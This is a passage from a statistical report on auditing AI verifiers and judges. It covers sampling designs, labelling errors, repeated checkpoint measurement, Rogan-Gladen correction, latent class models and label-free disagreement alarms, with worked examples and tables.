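A team can also use disagreement between verifiers to choose which accepted answers to label. It runs a second verifier on the accepted answers and labels a larger share of the ones that verifier rejects. It still has to label some that both accept, since AI verifiers tend to miss the same errors. If the team only wants to know which verifier catches more errors, it can skip the answers both accept. If one verifier catches 120 errors and the other catches 150, the other's detection rate is 1.25 times as high, however many errors both missed. Holtman and colleagues recommend this design for comparing two tests when the reference standard is costly, but a team can't use it to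 estimate either verifier's false-acceptance rate.

Sampling more hard problems can help because policies make more mistakes on them, which gives the sample more errors. This applies even though Zhou and colleagues found no consistent link between problem difficulty and error detection. The team then has to weight the results by how often each level of difficulty occurs in use.

Teams can also adjust the sampling as labels come in. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) describes a method that does this for tasks with as few as one rare case per million. Wruck, Yiannoutsos and Hughes (2006) propose a two-stage design that estimates specificity first and continues only if it is high enough. A team could likewise check a verifier's false alarms first and, if there are too many, abandon it before paying for thousands of labels on accepted answers.

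### A two-phase audit of a proof verifier

*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) used a design of this type to test an AI verifier. GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed each proof eight times with a reference solution, and the verifier accepted a proof only if no review found an error. Mathematicians then labelled 600 proofs, 150 from each of four groups that differed in how many reviews had found no error.

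| Reviews that found no error | Verdict | Share of all proofs | Labelled | Share with a substantive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | Accepted | 42.3% | 150 | 7.5% |
| 7 of 8 | Rejected | 7.8% | 150 | 30.2% |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | Rejected | 18.1% | 150 | 76.4% |
| 0 of 8 | Rejected | 31.8% | 150 | 96.4% |

Weighting each group by its share of all proofs gives a false-acceptance rate of about 6%. Pooling the 600 labels without weights would give under 4%. The difference is modest because half of all the proofs were wrong and a quarter of the sampled proofs came from the accepted group.

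Fang and colleagues report a "false-acceptance rate" of 8.7%, but they define it as the share of accepted proofs that the mathematicians rejected, which is the residual error rate. The real false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong proofs that the verifier accepted, is close to this figure only because the number of accepted proofs was close to the number of wrong ones.

### What planted errors can replace

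Planted errors are useful for testing a verifier on rare mistakes. The respiratory test study planned to add archived and artificially prepared specimens for infections too rare to appear often enough among its patients. A team could similarly plant a dangerous kind of error that might not occur once in 5,000 ordinary answers, to see whether the verifier can catch it at all.

A fixed set of planted errors can also show whether an update has changed the verifier. If the detection rate on that set drops from 95% to 80%, the policy can't be the cause, because the answers are the same. Planted errors in the labelling queue can also show whether the labellers are paying attention.

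But planted errors can't establish how often the verifier accepts the policy's own mistakes, which may be harder to spot. Combining the two kinds of error would make the estimate worse. Suppose the team in the two-phase example added 100 planted errors and the verifier caught 95. The combined false-acceptance rate would be 28%, although the verifier accepted 40% of the policy's own errors. The team should report the two rates separately.

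### When the labels are wrong

As with medical tests, labelling mistakes distort the results more when wrong answers are rare. Suppose labellers recognise every wrong answer but mark 1% of correct answers as wrong, and the verifier actually accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones.

| Policy error rate | Real false-acceptance rate | Measured false-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
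| 10% | 40% | 45% |
| 2% | 40% | 58% |
| 1% | 40% | 67% |
| 0.5% | 40% | 77% |

At a policy error rate of 1%, 10,000 answers contain 100 real errors. The labellers mark all 100 as wrong, along with 99 correct answers. The verifier accepts 40 of the real errors and 94 of the mislabelled answers, which is 134 of the 199 answers marked wrong.

Checking for this mistake takes little work. In the two-phase example, a 1% labelling error rate would add about nine mislabelled answers to the eight real errors among the accepted answers, and a second expert could recheck all 17. Pinterest does something similar when its estimate changes unexpectedly. Its AI labeller judges the same posts again, and experts review the posts that affected the estimate most before anyone treats the change as real.

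Errors that the labellers overlook are harder to find. If they recognised only half of the errors the verifier had missed, the eight they found would represent 160 missed errors in the full sample, and the real false-acceptance rate would be 57% instead of 40%. To look for these errors, the team needs a second opinion on a random subset of the answers marked correct.

In Fang and colleagues' audit, a second mathematician independently labelled 180 of the 600 proofs and agreed with the first on 89%. A third settled the disagreements. Fang and colleagues deliberately included many borderline proofs, so mathematicians would probably disagree less about ordinary answers. But if 1% of a policy's proofs are wrong, disagreements on even a few per cent of them would outnumber the real errors.

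The labellers shouldn't know the verifier's verdicts, since a rejection might make them search harder for a mistake. Mixing rejected and accepted answers in one queue helps hide the verdicts. In the two-phase example, it also raises the share of wrong answers from under 1% among accepted answers to 8% in the whole queue. Labellers might then miss fewer errors, since the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study found a larger share of cancers when cancer was common.

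If labellers and verifier are likely to overlook the same errors, the team needs a different kind of evidence. Pavlou and colleagues suggest combining several reference tests or comparing a test's results with what later happens to patients. For code, a team could combine human review with extra tests and check whether anyone later had to fix the program.

### Repeating the measurement

The false-acceptance rate can rise early in training, as it did in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, so a team should measure it soon after training begins and at each major checkpoint, as well as at the start and end. The measurement at each checkpoint should use new answers from that checkpoint.

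Small samples can detect only large changes in the false-acceptance rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40%, a team needs about 80 wrong answers from each of the two checkpoints. With simple random sampling, that means labelling about 4,000 answers per checkpoint if the policy gets 2% of answers wrong, and 16,000 if it gets 0.5% wrong. A team with a limited budget would learn more from measuring three checkpoints well than from measuring twenty with only a handful of wrong answers each.

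AI labellers make frequent measurement affordable. Dobi and colleagues report that their AI labeller costs about 95% less than human labellers, and that with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day they can detect changes of about 5% to 7% of the usual level. They send a random part of each day's sample to people to measure the AI labeller's error rate. Human checks would be even more important when auditing a verifier, because an AI labeller might overlook the same errors as the verifier.

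Results by kind of error help show whether a change in the overall rate comes from the verifier or from the mix of errors. But a sample that is large enough overall can be too small for each kind. Fang and colleagues labelled 100 proofs in each of six subjects. The share of accepted proofs that were wrong ranged from 6.8% in mathematical analysis (interval 2% to 13%) to 11.4% in differential geometry (6% to 19%). These intervals overlap too much to tell whether the verifier was less reliable in differential geometry.

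A team also needs a rule for when an estimate expires. It should expire immediately if the policy checkpoint, the verifier, or the verifier's prompt or cut-off changes, or if the questions people ask change substantially. A time limit of a few months would also be sensible, since a model's error rates can change while its name stays the same, as happened in *HALLMARK*.

Between full measurements, a small weekly audit can give an early warning. In the two-phase example, 0.85% of accepted answers were wrong, so a random 300 accepted answers would contain two or three errors on average. If that rate had not changed, seven or more errors would occur in fewer than 2% of weeks, so the team could treat seven errors as a sign that the estimate is out of date. The warning might be slow, because even if the error rate among accepted answers doubled, the audit would reach seven errors in only about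 a quarter of weeks.

The audit can also miss a worsening verifier when the policy is improving. Suppose the policy's errors fall from 200 to 100 per 10,000 answers while the false-acceptance rate rises from 40% to 80%. The verifier still misses 80 errors, so the weekly audit shows no change, even though the verifier now catches 20 errors instead of 120. The team should also track how many rejected answers are really wrong, and treat a fall from 120 to below about 90 as another reason to measure again. Such a fall could just mean that the policy makes fewer errors, and only new labels on accepted answers can show whether the verifier has worsened. Until those labels are ready, the cautious assumption is that the verifier catches none of the new policy's errors.

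## When old balanced data can be reweighted or corrected

A team waiting for labels on a new policy's answers may already have a balanced test set with hundreds of labelled errors. It can reweight the whole set, reweight groups of answers within it, or use the verifier's old error rates to correct a new count of accepted answers. Each method works only if part of the verifier's behaviour stays the same on the new policy's answers.

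### Reweighting to the new error rate

The simplest method reweights the old set to match the new policy's error rate, e. In a balanced set, each wrong answer gets a weight of 2e and each correct answer a weight of 2(1 − e). If e is 5%, a wrong answer counts as 0.1 answers and a correct one as 1.9. The weighted totals give the same residual error rate and share of false alarms as Bayes' rule.

Every wrong answer gets the same weight, so reweighting doesn't change the detection rate. The result is correct only if the mix of cases hasn't changed. The team also has to estimate e separately.

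### Reweighting by kind of answer

If the case mix has changed, a team can divide the errors into groups, or strata, and reweight them. The new false-acceptance rate is the earlier weighted average, w₁·a₁ + w₂·a₂ + …, where each w is a group's share of the new policy's errors and each a is the group's acceptance rate in the old set.

In the earlier example with obvious, moderate and subtle errors, a team that knew the strong policy's mix of errors would correctly calculate a false-acceptance rate of 64% from the old verdicts alone.

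Reweighting works only if the verifier's false-acceptance rate within each group of errors stays the same. If the strong policy's subtle errors were harder to detect than the old ones, and the verifier accepted 95% of them instead of 80%, the strong policy's actual overall false-acceptance rate would be 74%. The old set also has to contain enough errors of every kind. If it had 500 of the weak policy's errors but only 50 were subtle, we could estimate the weak policy's false-acceptance rate to within about 3 percentage points, but the strong policy's only to within about 8.

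Choosing the groups is harder than doing the sum:

- Difficulty is easy to record, but it is more useful for reweighting false alarms than detection rates, on which it had no consistent effect in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.
- The model that wrote the answer makes a large difference to detection, but a new policy has no answers in the old set.
- The kind of error is the most promising choice, but someone has to find and classify a sample of the new policy's errors.

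Taking that sample from the answers the verifier rejected would underrepresent subtle errors, because the verifier misses most of them. In the example, only 39% of the strong policy's rejected errors are subtle, and using that mix would give a false-acceptance rate of 46% instead of 64%. Dividing the number of rejected errors in each group by that group's old detection rate corrects the mix, as long as the old rates still hold and the verifier catches at least some errors of every kind.

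### The Rogan and Gladen correction

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. For a verifier with false-acceptance rate a and false-alarm rate f, it becomes:

policy accuracy = (share of answers accepted − a) / (1 − a − f)

The verifier accepts a share 1 − f of correct answers and a share a of wrong ones, so the share of all answers it accepts is a + accuracy × (1 − a − f). Solving for accuracy gives the correction formula. With two possible verdicts, this is the same calculation as the label-shift method of Lipton and colleagues.

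Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for AI judges. People label a calibration set, which gives a and f, and the judge then checks a much larger set without labels. If A is the corrected accuracy, p the share accepted, n the number of answers the judge checked, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of correct and wrong calibration answers, the variance of A is approximately:

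[p(1 − p)/n + A²·f(1 − f)/m₁ + (1 − A)²·a(1 − a)/m₀] / (1 − a − f)²

The first term comes from the large set and the other two from the calibration set. Adding answers to the large set shrinks only the first term. The denominator is the square of Youden's J, so the interval is very wide when the judge barely separates right from wrong answers.

When errors are rare, the corrected estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a rapid HIV test. Twelve of 225 pregnant women tested positive (5.3%), and the correction lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The estimate of the test's specificity came from 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected prevalence would have been 5.7% if none of them had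 tested positive, and below zero if two had.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on human votes comparing six chatbots' answers with other models' answers. They calibrated the judge on a random tenth of each chatbot's comparisons, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven judges they assessed was accurate enough for the correction to estimate the win rate better than the same number of human labels would on their own.

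The calibration and test answers in that experiment came from the same chatbot, so it doesn't show that error rates measured on one model apply to another. In a separate simulation, Lee and colleagues changed the share of correct answers between the calibration and test sets, and the correction stayed unbiased, unlike the alternatives. But they kept the judge's error rates fixed, so the simulation tests only a prevalence shift. They acknowledge that features such as length or style could change those rates, and suggest correcting short and long answers separately.

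### How the correction fails when errors become subtler

Suppose a verifier catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers on a balanced calibration set. The new policy is right 95% of the time, but the verifier now catches only 40% of its errors.

| For 10,000 answers | If the old rates still held | With subtler errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 8,550 | 8,550 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50 | 300 |
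| Share accepted | 86.0% | 88.5% |
| Corrected accuracy | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| Estimated policy error rate | 5.0% | 1.9% |
| Real policy error rate | 5.0% | 5.0% |

As in the earlier label-shift example, the correction mistakes the extra acceptances for a sign of a better policy.

A confidence interval gives little protection, because more old data narrows it around the same wrong estimate. With 500 correct and 500 wrong calibration answers, the interval around 98.1% extends down to about 95% and barely reaches the true value. With 2,500 of each, it runs from 96.5% to 99.8% and excludes the true value.

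The most efficient calibration set also makes this failure harder to notice. To get the narrowest interval here, Lee and colleagues' rule would put about 885 of 1,000 calibration labels on correct answers and 115 on wrong ones. That makes sense if the rates are stable, but it leaves few wrong answers for estimating the rate most likely to change.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of the mistake when a team calibrates a judge on one model and applies the result to another. In this report's terms, with e as the new policy's real error rate:

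overestimate of accuracy = [e × (rise in a) − (1 − e) × (rise in f)] / (1 − old a − old f)

In the example, this is 0.05 × 0.5 / 0.8, or 3.1 points. A change in the false-alarm rate has 19 times as much effect as an equal change in the false-acceptance rate, because there are 19 correct answers for every wrong one. If the false-alarm rate had also risen, from 10% to 12.6%, the effects of the two changes would have cancelled out and the correction would have returned 95%. The team would then have the right policy error rate but still not know that the verifier accepts 60% of wrong answers instead of 10%.

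Fiedler found a severe failure of correction with real models. Two AI judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice biology questions, with the final answer letter removed. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. When Fiedler calibrated one judge, Mistral Large, on Qwen's answers and applied the correction to both models, Gemma came out 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. Gemma also came out behind in the uncorrected verdicts, but by only 12.7 points, so the correction increased the error.

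False alarms caused most of this. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The error was therefore in the opposite direction from the worked example, so a team can't assume that old calibration data will always make a new policy look better than it is.

### Estimating error rates without labels

Latent class models can estimate verifiers' error rates without labels. They treat the correctness of each answer as hidden and estimate it along with the error rates, using several verdicts on each answer. The standard version, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, assumes that the verdicts are independent once we know whether the answer is right. For example, if three verifiers each catch 90% of errors independently, all three should catch the same error about 73% of the time. The model infers the error rates from such patterns of agreement.

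The method fails when verifiers make the same mistakes. Suppose 500 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and three verifiers never reject a correct answer. They all miss the same 300 errors, and each independently catches 90% of the other 200. The 300 get the same verdicts as correct answers, so the method counts them as correct. It estimates a policy error rate of 2% and a false-acceptance rate of 10% for each verifier, but the real figures are 5% and 64%. Adding a fourth verifier that misses the same 300 errors wouldn't help.

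*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives a similar warning about medical tests whose sensitivities all depend on how severe the disease is.

Asking one verifier the same question repeatedly is even less informative. Zhang and Martinez collected ten verdicts per answer for 42 combinations of seven open models, three prompts and two sets of answers. On the balanced set, the ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The standard model's 95% interval for the false-acceptance rate missed the true value in all 42 combinations. When a verifier repeats the same mistake, its verdicts agree, and the standard model counts that agreement as evidence of accuracy.

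They then added a parameter for the correlation between repeated verdicts. On the balanced set, the new intervals contained the true false-acceptance rate in 19 of 21 cases, but their average width was 53 percentage points. On the harder, unbalanced set, they contained it in 12 of 21. The method also needs at least five verdicts per answer. It can't detect errors that the verifier accepts every time, so it estimates their number from an assumed statistical distribution.

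Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly worse than a simple majority vote at 72.0%. Some items were ambiguous even to people, but the judges' errors were still strongly correlated on items where most people agreed.

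Stronger judges may share more of their mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers with a known better one. The models averaged 92% accuracy, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models.

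### Checks on whether old error rates still apply

The most direct check is to label a small on-policy sample. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) calibrates a judge's scores on one policy, then compares its predictions with trusted labels on a few answers from each new policy. In the paper's experiment, GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels. The calibration passed for three policies and failed for one designed to be unhelpful, whose answers the judge overrated.

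In the worked example, labelling 200 random accepted answers would probably be enough to detect the change. The team would expect to find no errors or perhaps one, but would find about seven on average. The team could easily miss a smaller change. If the policy erred 1% of the time and the false-acceptance rate rose from 10% to 30%, a sample of 200 accepted answers would contain no errors about half the time. The team would also miss any errors that the labellers overlook.

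Comparing the false-acceptance and false-alarm rates separately is safer than checking only an average, because extra false alarms can hide extra false acceptances. Fiedler recommends comparing the judge's J on each model, with confidence intervals. This gave a clear warning on biology questions. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, even though the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen when the two were almost equal.

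You can check whether the verifier's scores have changed without labeling new answers. If errors have only become rarer, the distribution of new scores should be a mix of the old distributions for wrong and correct answers, in new proportions. A cluster of scores that was rare in both groups means that something else has changed, although it could be a harmless change in style. This check misses the errors that matter most, which are wrong answers that score the same as typical correct ones. They fit the mix and make the policy look better.

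Yes-or-no verdicts allow a cruder version of this check. Under the old rates in the worked example, the verifier should accept between 10% and 90% of answers, whatever the policy's accuracy. It actually accepted 88.5%, which is within that range, so the check finds no problem. If false alarms had fallen to 5%, it would have accepted 93.3%, and the correction would have returned an accuracy of 104%. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible estimate can mean the old error rates don't apply to the new group. But it can also come from too little calibration data. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected figures fell below zero.

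Growing disagreement among verifiers is another warning sign. If two verifiers give different verdicts on an answer, one of them must be wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this fact to build an alarm that needs no labels. For every possible number of correct answers, a program checks whether verifiers that all meet a chosen standard could have given the observed verdicts. If the answer is no for every number, at least one verifier falls below the standard. The alarm gives no false positives, but it doesn't identify the faulty verifier.

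The absence of an alarm proves little, because verifiers that miss the same errors don't disagree about them. In Kohli's experiment, 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong. Even when verifiers miss errors independently, their disagreements about correct answers can hide a drop in error detection. Suppose two verifiers each reject a random 10% of correct answers, and 5% of answers are wrong. If both verifiers' detection rates fell from 90% to 40%, they would disagree on 195 of 1,000 answers instead of 180, an increase that could be due to chance.

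Disagreement with a second verifier would be more informative if the two tended to make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so many of the disagreements would come from their mistakes, and someone would have to label a sample to find out which.
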